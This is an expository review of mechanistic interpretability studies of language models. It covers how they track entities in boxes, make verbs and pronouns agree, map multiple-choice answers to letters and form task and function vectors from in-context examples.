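Linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's residual stream at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the" predicted whether an object mentioned in the prompt was in the queried box with almost 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). At this point, the model therefore seems to have information about the queried box but not a full record of what is in every box.

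The model could keep an inventory elsewhere or in a form that linear probes miss. However, the researchers also could not read the boxes' intermediate contents from the sentences describing the operations. If the model applied the operations one after another, earlier states of the queried box should appear in earlier layers, but they did not. The results fit a model that collects the relevant sentences in parallel once it reaches the question. Transformers can also work in other ways. Tang and colleagues cite small models that other researchers fine-tuned to combine a series of changes layer by layer.

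The model handles adding an object to a box much as it handles the box's original description. It uses the same four-step process and the same directions to pass on the object's place, although many of the early heads differ. To remove an object, the model instead attaches a "remove" tag to it, which makes that object less likely as an answer for any box. Erasing the tag at the object's position in the "remove" sentence often made the model list the object again, while erasing it at the box label did not.

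In the standard test prompts, there is only one of each object, so removing it from every box always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on prompts where it matters which box the object is removed from. The table gives the share of prompts in which the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
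| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the prompt says to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The two pills are the clearest test. The instruction about the hat is impossible to follow, and even a human reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected 73% of the failures with the pills but only 24% of those with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right. The 70-billion-parameter model almost never failed with the peach, so a permanent tag on the object can't be the whole explanation for that model.

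Oh and Demberg investigated swaps. In one of their prompts, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. Next come an instruction to swap the contents of R and S and a question about what is in Box R. The model could rewrite the contents of both boxes immediately after the swap, or it could leave the original bindings alone and redirect the search when the question comes. In the second case, the question about R starts with tag 0, the swap changes it to tag 1, and the model retrieves the sock from its original sentence.

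Activation patching supported the second account. In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Patching the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, mostly on the box in the question. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes.

The researchers then used path patching to find a *rebinding circuit* of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With the remaining heads ablated, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Similar circuits in three other Gemma and Llama models recovered most or all of the full models' accuracy.

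One group of heads in the circuit determines where in the prompt the model gets its answer. Oh and Demberg took a prompt whose answer was in the first sentence and copied only these heads' attention weights from it into the original prompt. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the object in the original prompt's first sentence, by 6.79. In a control with different objects but the same layout, copying the weights raised the logit of the other prompt's answer, "egg", by 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a location rather than a particular object.

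The attention heads seem to find this location by matching tags. A head compares a query with keys, so changing the tag in either should redirect its attention, and changing both in the same way should cancel out. This happened in Gemma2-9B, but the pattern was much weaker in Gemma3-12B. In the two Llama models, the keys mattered most and changing both did not cancel out. The evidence that the search can be redirected at the question is therefore broader than the evidence for how the heads carry it out. All of these circuits come from prompts with a single swap, although the patching results held with more boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

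### The same entity in several contexts

An entity can also have two values for the same attribute at once, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Beliefs, memories and hypothetical situations create similar contexts, which the linguist Gilles Fauconnier called *mental spaces*. Many theories of meaning treat these contexts separately because the contexts follow different logical rules, but Fauconnier saw them all as products of one operation.

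Steele and colleagues tested whether language models use one mechanism for all of them. They propose that a model stores each value in a *slot* and uses a separate *router* to select the space it reads from. To find the router, they trained a small set of directions on pairs of prompts. Copying an activation's component along these directions from one prompt to the other had to change which value the model gave. They then tried directions trained on one kind of space, such as hypotheticals, on others, such as beliefs, and measured

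transfer = (success on other kinds − success of random directions) / (success on the original kind − success of random directions)

The result was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. This is good evidence that the spaces share part of their machinery, but Qwen and Falcon3 only just exceeded the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance. Pythia had the highest score, but in a separate test it was no better than chance at giving the value for a particular space, so it is unclear how much the shared directions contribute to its correct answers.

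Combined spaces follow a related pattern. Larger models used the same slot for "Alice used to believe" and "Alice believes", but separate routers. Directions that controlled the stored value transferred almost completely between past and present beliefs, but directions that selected the space did not transfer at all.

The slot does not appear to hold a lasting record either. In prompts about two objects, probes at a later mention of one object identified its colours only slightly better than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the value from the original sentence when a question requires it, much as the models in the box studies did.

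## How models make verbs and pronouns agree

The verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In *agreement*, the form of a word depends on a property of an earlier word, such as its number or gender. Agreement is different from reference, which is working out whom a pronoun stands for. In "Ann told Mary that she had won", "she" agrees with both names and could refer to either woman.

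To make a verb agree with its subject, the model has to detect the subject's number, move that information to the position just before the verb, and raise the logits of the matching verb forms. The task is harder when a noun with a different number, called a *distractor*, comes between the subject and the verb. A model that relied on the nearest noun would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are".

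### Number features and clause boundaries

Marks and colleagues looked for these steps in Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoder features as the nodes of the circuit. They compared prompts that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". They kept the features with the largest estimated effect on the choice between "does" and "do".

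The resulting circuit has two pathways, and both begin with features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these features promote matching verb forms in general. The other pathway uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. It moves the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase, where other features promote singular or plural verbs.

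This circuit overlaps substantially with the one for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to process the two constructions mostly the same way. It overlaps less with the circuits for "The parents" and for the verb inside the relative clause ("that the managers like"), where the subject comes right before its verb.

The circuit that the researchers labelled by hand has only 86 nodes because they set a high threshold to keep the number manageable. Its faithfulness is just 0.21, so most of the model's preference for the right verb comes from parts outside the circuit. Across all four kinds of sentence, they report that feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits need about 1,500 nodes to explain half. But the feature circuits also include the autoencoders' error terms, and removing the residual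 stream error terms severely disrupted the model.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, note that this method also gave circuits of fewer than 250 nodes in the much larger Gemma-2-2B. They add that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later found equally sparse neuron circuits, so the advantage of features over neurons may depend on how researchers choose the neurons.

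### One number signal for English and Spanish

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) investigated whether Gemma 2B handles agreement the same way in English and Spanish. They patched activations between prompts with singular and plural subjects. In English, the subject's number reached the last position mainly through attention head 13.7, whose outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along a single direction.

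One neuron in the same layer's MLP takes this signal as input and has a large effect on which verb form the model predicts. Neurons in Gemma's MLPs can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so this neuron can promote both plural and singular verbs. It raises the logits of "are" and "were" when it is positive, and those of "is" and "has" when it is negative.

The same head and the same MLP were important in Spanish, although the MLP in layer 17 contributed more than it did in English, partly through neurons that are not specific to English. To test whether the two languages share the number signal itself, the researchers took the direction v from English sentences and used it to change the head's output on Spanish ones:

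new output = old output ± α · v

The number α sets the size of the change. Adding the direction turned singular Spanish predictions into plural ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. The other most likely tokens stayed mostly the same, so general damage to the model does not explain the change in the verb.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B also rely on one leading head. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects, but reversed it only with plural ones. English and Spanish are fairly closely related, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't claim that the result extends to more distant languages or other model families.

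### How the circuit changes during training

Yao and colleagues tracked agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Early on, the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". By the end of training, this had fallen to 94.8%, and the remaining errors involved distractors whose number differed from the subject's, such as "cabinet" after "keys".

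To find out which components produce this behaviour, the researchers measured the gap G between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs, and calculated

necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_ablated is the gap after mean-ablating a component, and G_swapped is the gap after inserting the component's activations from the other prompt in the pair. G_other is the gap between the same two verbs on that other prompt, so it is normally negative. A component that fully controls the choice scores 100% on both.

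At the subject's position, the number of neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures generally fell during training, though unevenly, while accuracy hardly changed. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but had risen back to 41 by step 50,000. These figures are approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The core of the set was more stable, as 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in it at the end of training.

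The heads that carry the number also changed. Early on, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all of this information, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important. Many of the neurons that had acted through 15.7 now acted through 13.7. (Gemma 2B's main head is also called 13.7, but this is a coincidence.) None of the Pythia models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, so a list of agreement heads may hold for only one stage.

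In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to head 13.7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns, but barely distinguish singular nouns from words that are not nouns. Singular therefore seems to be the default, which fits the models' early preference for singular verbs. The other eight neurons act just before the verb. Some promote the correct verb form, while others suppress it, much like the negative heads in the name task.

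Ablating this circuit lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity was 78%. Replacing its activations with those from the other prompt changed the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when running the model on that prompt, so its sufficiency was 83%. The circuit also worked on relative clauses, simple sentences and examples from Wikipedia, with necessity between 67% and 86%. It failed when the researchers added an adverb at the end of the prompt.

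The circuit describes only one route through the mechanism. Head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition also carry the number, and the researchers selected some of the neurons by hand. They left out the first MLP because ablating it disrupts the model in general, but they suspect that it first determines the subject's number. If so, the circuit explains how the information moves but not where it comes from.

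### Agreement in GPT-2

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) hypothesized that some attention block or MLP computes the subject's grammatical number. For each block, they trained a mask that keeps only the neurons whose combined output separates singular from plural subjects. They then ablated these neurons to see whether the model needs them.

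In GPT-2 small, ablating a circuit in layer 6's attention block made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with two distractors. Ablating random sets of the same number of neurons did not make it worse. The same block was important for reflexive pronouns, as in "the consultants injured themselves". In GPT-2 Medium, the same method again found a circuit for reflexive pronouns, but it found no single circuit whose removal broke subject-verb agreement.

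One possible reason is self-repair, since most attention layers contained neurons that could separate singular from plural subjects. Lepori and colleagues also warn that their method can't show that a model doesn't perform a computation, so the negative result for GPT-2 Medium is weak evidence about how that model handles agreement.

A search over attention heads in GPT-2 small gave less clear results. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) tested prompts such as "Alice", where the model has to choose between "walks" and "walk", and found that the most influential head was in the last layer. A circuit of 12 heads got 65% of these prompts right, compared with 70% for the full model. For plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads got 53% right, compared with 88% for the full model, and the most complex prompts needed 125 of the model's 144 heads. The smaller circuits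 are weak evidence about where agreement takes place because their accuracies are so close to guessing, and Africa is also sceptical of them.

### Choosing a pronoun from a name or noun

The prompt "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he". Only one person is mentioned, so the reference is clear, but the model has to infer a gender from the name and carry it to the end of the prompt. In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to search GPT-2 small for the circuit that does this. Their corrupted prompts resembled "That person is a really great friend, isn't", which has the same structure but doesn't indicate gender.

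According to the summary by Conmy and colleagues, heads 4.3 and 6.0 pass the information through MLP 7 to heads 9.7 and 10.9, which write the expected pronoun to the output. This information affects what the later heads copy, not where they attend.

Conmy and colleagues repeated the search with separate nodes for the name, "is", "person" and the two pieces of "isn't". MLPs played a larger part than in the name task, which makes sense because copying "Dave" is not enough when the answer is "he". The researchers also regard the circuit as early evidence that models collect information at tokens between the source and the answer, a pattern that later studies of sentiment examined in more detail.

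*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traced how a model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". It divided the model's weights into small components and found a graph of 150 of them that matter for this prediction. The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only the components in the graph raised this to 1.000, but an adversarial test designed to expose missing parts lowered it to 0.443, so the graph misses some of the computation. The 1.000 is also a mismatch if the aim is to reproduce the model, because it is well above 0.586.

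### The stated pronoun or the expected one

The meaning of "princess" includes a gender, but the meaning of "technician" does not. A model may still associate technicians with men, even when the text uses another pronoun:

"The technician mentioned that they were tired. The customer was cheerful, because she had just come back from a holiday. The technician announced that ___ had fixed the printer."

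A model answers "they" if it follows the pronoun stated for the technician, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it relies on the stereotype. This task combines agreement with reference, because the model must connect the blank to the technician before it can reuse the right pronoun. In earlier tests, adding a single sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no errors.

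In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for all three strategies in six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They trained sets of directions in the residual stream so that swapping the values along them between two prompts would change the pronoun as one of the strategies predicts. Success rates at the best layer ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, so each model has directions through which each strategy can change the answer.

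To see whether the three sets of directions were distinct, the researchers tested each set on prompts designed to isolate the other strategies. The directions for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the other two sets. The directions for the stated pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Both link a pronoun to "technician", the first because of the text and the second because of an association learned in training.

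Trinley and colleagues then combined the strategies in a formula much like the one for the three binding routes, where each strategy adds to the logit of the pronoun it favours. They applied it to ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. The similarity between the formula's probabilities and the models' ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as explaining 91 to 99.5% of behaviour, but the measure compares probability distributions and doesn't count correctly predicted answers. High scores are also easy to get, since the stereotype alone reached at least 0.87 in every model.

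Leaving the stated pronoun out of the formula often made little difference, and the researchers conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotypes. But the comparison is somewhat uneven because the formula has a separate weight for each pronoun under recency and under stereotype, but only one for the stated pronoun. It can therefore fit those two factors more closely to the data.

The evidence is firmer for heads that retrieve the pronoun together with the occupation. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating 11 such heads lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.16, while ablating 11 random heads had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating 11 heads chosen in the same way did no more damage than ablating random ones. The researchers believe the model uses these heads for both the stated pronoun and the stereotype, which would explain why the pronoun and stereotype directions overlap.

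### Separating facts from stereotypes

If a model uses the same parts for "the woman is nice, isn't she" and "the nurse is nice, isn't she", removing the stereotype could also damage its representation of word meanings. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. It used edge attribution patching to find circuits for factual prompts, in which a word, name or pronoun indicates gender, and for stereotyped prompts, in which an occupation or adjective only suggests it.

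Circuits found on one kind of prompt often worked on the other. In Llama, the circuit that predicts a gender word from a stereotype recovered all of the model's performance on prompts such as "She identifies as". Circuits transferred better between tasks with the same kind of answer, so much of the transfer may come from the last steps, where any circuit that predicts "she" or "female" has to raise that word's logit. The transfer alone doesn't establish that the model treats "nurse" and "woman" alike from the start.

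The researchers then zeroed the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The table gives the average probability of each kind of answer, in percent.

| Answer | Stereotyped prompts, before | After | Factual prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7 | 47.0 | 91.5 | 79.9 |
| Opposite gender | 28.9 | 23.8 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Neutral ("they", "person") | 3.4 | 29.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 |

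This would look like a success on a benchmark that tested only stereotypes, but the model also became less reliable about words like "woman". Ablating neurons did less damage on factual prompts, so the two kinds of knowledge are partly separable, but it did not separate them cleanly.

Removing gender altogether is easier when a task doesn't need it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. They then ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. A language model, however, still needs factual gender to choose the right pronoun after "princess".

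## How models find an item by its place in a list

Some tasks depend on an item's position in a list, whereas agreement depends on the properties of an earlier word. A programmer describes a function's arguments in order, for example, and a student who thinks the third option in a test is right has to write "C". Two studies from 2023 looked for the circuits behind these behaviours, one in a tiny model and the other in a model with 70 billion parameters.

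### Completing a Python docstring

A docstring is a description that programmers write under the first line of a function. By a common convention, it has one line for each argument, in the same order as the function's header. Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a four-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on ordinary text and Python code, chooses the argument for the next line. Conmy and colleagues illustrate the task with six argument names, as in this shortened prompt:

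```
def f(files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """...
    :param state: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next word should be "shape". A model could find it by looking up "size" in the header and taking the name that follows. An ordinary docstring starts with the first argument, so there the model could also count lines and, on line three, take the header's third name. Or it could take the first name without a description. The model got about 75% of ordinary docstrings right, and the researchers were fairly sure it used both the look-up and the counting to some extent.

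They studied only the look-up, and added names to the header so that the other methods would fail. In the example, counting would give "state", and picking the first name without a description would give "files". The model still chose the right name in 56% of such prompts, compared with 17% for guessing among the six names. So this circuit finds an item by its place relative to another item, and the counting method remains unexplained.

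Two chains of heads, each three heads long, meet at the final "param":

- **In the header**, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies this information from the comma to "shape". The position of "shape" now holds the information "preceded by 'size'".
- **In the docstring**, head 0.2 marks "size" as a word that follows "param". At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head, attends to "size" and copies it to the end of the prompt.

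Both chains end in heads 3.0 and 3.6. These heads' query contains "size" from the docstring, which matches the key at "shape". The heads therefore attend to "shape" about twice as much as to the other names and raise its logit.

The evidence comes from replacing some names and patching the resulting activations into the normal run. When the researchers replaced "state" and "size" in the header, the information that mattered was at "size" before layer 1, mostly at the comma before layer 2, and at "shape" before layer 3. The role of head 0.2 is less certain because "param" stayed the same in their main experiments.

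Three layers should be enough for chains of this length. A three-layer model of the same kind could not do the task, but one with MLPs could, so the first model probably did not fail for lack of layers.

### Position from the causal mask

Both "state" and "size" follow "param" in the docstring, so a simple induction head would attend to them equally. Head 1.4 attends more to the later one. Swapping the two names' positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, barely changed the head's attention, so the difference probably comes mostly from something else.

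Models can also get position information from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head gives every visible token the same score, the first token gets 1/10 of the attention at position 10 and 1/40 at position 40. The first token's share of the head's output therefore shrinks as the text goes on, and later heads can use it as a signal of position.

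Head 0.4 behaves roughly like this. When the researchers swapped its attention patterns at "state" and "size", head 1.4 preferred "state" instead.

### One head with several jobs

Head 1.4 copies a recent token when it is at a comma and acts as an induction head when it is at "param". In short test sequences, the current token largely determined which it did. At ordinary words such as "lemon", the head attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means a head is inactive. Context also matters, since a comma right after an equals sign triggered induction instead. This may help the model with default values such as "size=None".

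A follow-up study examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens, but many of its patterns did not fit any of the simple categories. For instance, at the start of an indented line, it often attended to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

The researchers tested whether three of these behaviours matter. They built prompts that elicit each one, then forced the head to attend only to the start marker at the relevant position. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was right.

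| Behaviour | Normal attention | Attention forced to the start marker |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% | 80% |

The prompts came from only three templates, but the drops are large enough that labeling a component with a single purpose seems risky, as it did for the negative heads in the name task.

The circuit also explains only part of the model's performance. With all but eight heads resample-ablated, the model got 42% of the prompts right, compared with 56% normally. Removing two unhelpful heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. The eight heads therefore recover 25 of the intact model's 39 percentage points above chance, but only 25 of the improved model's 55. Heimersheim and Janiak say their circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance. Adding three more heads to the eight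 raised accuracy to 58%, but the explanation does not include them.

### Multiple choice at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the largest Chinchilla model, which has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. They used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options. They did not ask how the model knows the right answer, only how it gets from the answer's text to its letter. Smaller Chinchilla models can't do this, as their accuracy on the full benchmark suggests:

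| Parameters | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did better than chance only when it didn't have to answer with a letter. It also failed at questions that only asked which option matched a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. Newer models don't need to be large to answer such questions. In *MIB*, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 100% on questions about colours stated in the prompt.

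The search began with each component's direct effect on the logits. With the final normalisation held fixed, this is

direct effect = W_U · f / RMS

where f is the component's output, W_U the unembedding matrix and RMS the root mean square of the residual stream. Subtracting the average contribution to A, B, C and D leaves the component's effect on the choice between them. A single run gives this figure for every component. Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of all the positive contributions to the right letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

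Patching the components one at a time gave messier results. Their effects varied a lot between prompts, and almost all the components seemed to hurt performance when the right answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this but mention self-repair as a possible cause.

The most interesting of the 32 heads are the *correct letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and raise its logit. Others attend to all four letters or always to the same one, and some late heads seem to amplify signals already present. Most of the 13 MLPs strongly favour one or two particular letters. So the model's apparently general skill comes partly from components that can't be implementing a general rule on their own.

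### Finding the letter that belongs to the answer

In an option such as "(C) a socialist revolution", the letter comes before the text, so the model's representation of "C" contains no information about that text. The same is true of "Tim" in "Tim loves tea". Another component therefore has to identify the right text first.

Path patching pointed to a group of heads called *content gatherers*, especially head 24.18. They attend from the end of the prompt to the last words of the correct option, and the correct letter heads use their output to form queries. For these queries to match the correct letter, the output needs to contain something that the option's text and letter share. An obvious candidate is their place in the list, since the third text belongs to the third letter.

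Lieberum and colleagues tested this idea by simplifying the correct letter heads. They collected queries from the end of 1,024 prompts and keys from the four letters, then split each vector into an average (q̄ or k̄) and a deviation from it (δq or δk):

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same for all four letters. The third would help if the right letter's key contained a general signal that the letter is correct, but in practice only the last term identified the answer.

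Three directions captured 65 to 80% of the variation in these deviations. Three is the expected number, since there are four letters and any four points fit into three dimensions. The useful finding is that computing the attention from only these three directions worked as well as using the full vectors. In the most influential head, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the correct corner. The values could also be compressed to three directions, but these were specific to the letters A to D.

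### The "Nth item" and its limits

If the three directions stand for "first item", "second item" and so on, changing the labels should not matter. The researchers tried several changes:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recover a third to a half of the loss |
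| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The model does poorly, and the correct letter heads contribute almost nothing |

With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were closer to the average, which weakens the match between them. The three directions therefore seem to represent partly order and partly something specific to A, B, C and D. They may instead represent only order, but do so weakly for unfamiliar labels because the model saw few such lists in training. They probably do not represent absolute position in the text, since the patching worked between prompts of different lengths.

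Lieberum and colleagues summarised what the heads do in a few lines of pseudocode, which numbers the items, finds the number of the right one, and copies the label at that place. They regard this as a first approximation. For example, the pseudocode doesn't specify what the heads would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

The existing methods of measuring direct contributions, inspecting attention patterns and patching all scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters. Interpreting the features was much harder, and classifying the heads by hand took a lot of work. The earlier part of the circuit is mostly unknown, including how the content gatherers select the right text.

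### How models adapt to unusual symbols

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied smaller open models on MMLU, the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag, and questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They took two versions of a question with the right option in different places, and copied the residual stream at the last token from one to the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying it at layer 24 of 32 or later decisively changed the answer, mostly because of a single attention head. The logit lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29.

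The same layers mattered on all three datasets, even though the model's accuracy varied widely. MLPs raised the logits of all four letters, while a few attention heads per layer told them apart. The ability to give the right letter appeared quite suddenly during training. On the colour questions, the base version of Olmo went from near chance to nearly 100% accuracy between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

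When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen2.5-1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so at layer 23. When the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the letters A to D never got much probability.

Another patching experiment helps separate place from symbol. When the right option stayed in the same place but its label changed from a letter to a number, layer 29 of Olmo was decisive instead of layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's place and layer 29 the symbol at that place. If so, a model can compute the "Nth item" as an intermediate result before it selects a symbol.

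### Deciding first and binding later

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this order of events in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to read the correct option from the residual stream, using science questions with options labelled A to D. In these prompts, the third option is always C, so a probe could be reading either its place or its letter. To separate the two, they shuffled the labels, left the option texts in place, and applied the same probes.

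| Where the probe reads | Place of the right text | Symbol to output |
|---|---|---|
| After the last option, in middle layers | Accurate | Fails |
| Just before the answer, in late layers | Fails | Nearly perfect |

The models therefore seem to represent the winning option's place as soon as they have read the list, but its symbol only when they are about to answer. According to Wong and colleagues, the experiments in *MIB* also suggest that models first compute the right option's place in the list and then use it to retrieve the symbol.

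But patching the information that the probe reads had almost no effect after the last option and a large effect at the bracket just before the answer. The early record of the winner's place may be a by-product, or the model may use it in a form that the probe doesn't capture.

The causal evidence is better for a signal at the end of each option, where one direction indicates whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues swapped the labels of the right option and a wrong one, then copied in the values along this direction from the original prompt, matching options by letter. This recovered 87% of the lost preference for the original letter in Llama and 45% in Qwen. Matching options by text instead had almost no effect.

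They conclude that the signal is tied to the symbol, but the result fits a simple "this option is correct" signal just as well. The option with the right text was correct in both prompts, so copying its value would change little under either explanation.

Copying the whole vector to the option with the same text did bring back the original letter, almost completely in Llama and by 76% in Qwen. The text had not moved, so its place alone can't explain this result. The vector at the end of an option probably also contains the option's letter, so models may start to link texts and letters well before they answer.

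### What remains of the enumeration account

These results mostly refine the enumeration account. They support an intermediate record of place, but make it unlikely that the model finds a label by place alone. Models differ in how far they separate place from label. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, Llama's representations of them still mostly followed their order in the list, while Qwen's changed substantially. A mixture of place and label information like Qwen's could explain why random letters weakened the match in Chinchilla, but nobody has tested this in Chinchilla. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found four heads whose attention to the option labels varied with the set of symbols used.

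Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) present a rival account in *Listening to the Wise Few*. In 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they found middle-layer heads that select an option by its meaning, whatever its label. They compared a head's query at the end of the prompt with its key at the end of each option, leaving out the adjustment for position. On HellaSwag, choosing the option whose key best matched the query was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own answer.

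Tulchinskii and colleagues argue that copying by position can't explain these heads. However, they measured the match after the option's text, where its meaning is available, while Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the label before the text. Heads that select by meaning could therefore play the same role as content gatherers, and the model would still need a way to find the chosen text's label.

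Outside of tests, models also retrieve a place before a symbol, as the box-tracking circuits showed. On simple lists of pairs, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that one group of heads represents which pair the question is about, and another then retrieves the token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined models that list the letters next to a certain shape in a row of image panels. After each letter, 16 heads link it to the panel it came from, which the model uses to find where to continue. When the next matching panel contained the same letter, the model correctly repeated it in 95.8% of lists, so it was tracking the panel and not just the letter. The docstring circuit looks up the previous name instead, which is safe in Python because a function can't have two arguments with the same name.

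## How examples in a prompt become a task representation

A capable model that reads "fast → slow, old → young, wet →" will usually continue with "dry". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task from two examples, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. An induction head alone can't produce this answer, because the prompt contains no "dry" to copy.

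One explanation is that the model condenses the examples into an internal representation of the task ("give the opposite") and then applies it to the new word. In October 2023, two groups reported vectors that seem to act as this representation. The *task vector* is the whole residual stream at one position, and the *function vector* is the sum of a few attention heads' outputs.

### Task vectors

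Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on a prompt of examples and saved the residual stream at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. If the word before that arrow were "wet", the saved vector might already contain the answer "dry" as well as the task, so they used an unrelated word, such as "tall". They then ran the model on "wet →" alone and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. This second prompt has no examples, so any information about the task has to come from the vector.

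Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10 to 20% without the vector.

The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts about the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 95% of the time. So the layers after this point seem to make little direct use of the examples. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they didn't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

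### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token. Their recipe has six steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Scramble the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that the examples no longer show a consistent task ("fast → young, old → slow, wet →").
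3. On a scrambled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this effect over all tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, these are 10 of the 448 heads, and in Llama 2 70B they are 100 of 5,120.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task. This sum is the function vector.
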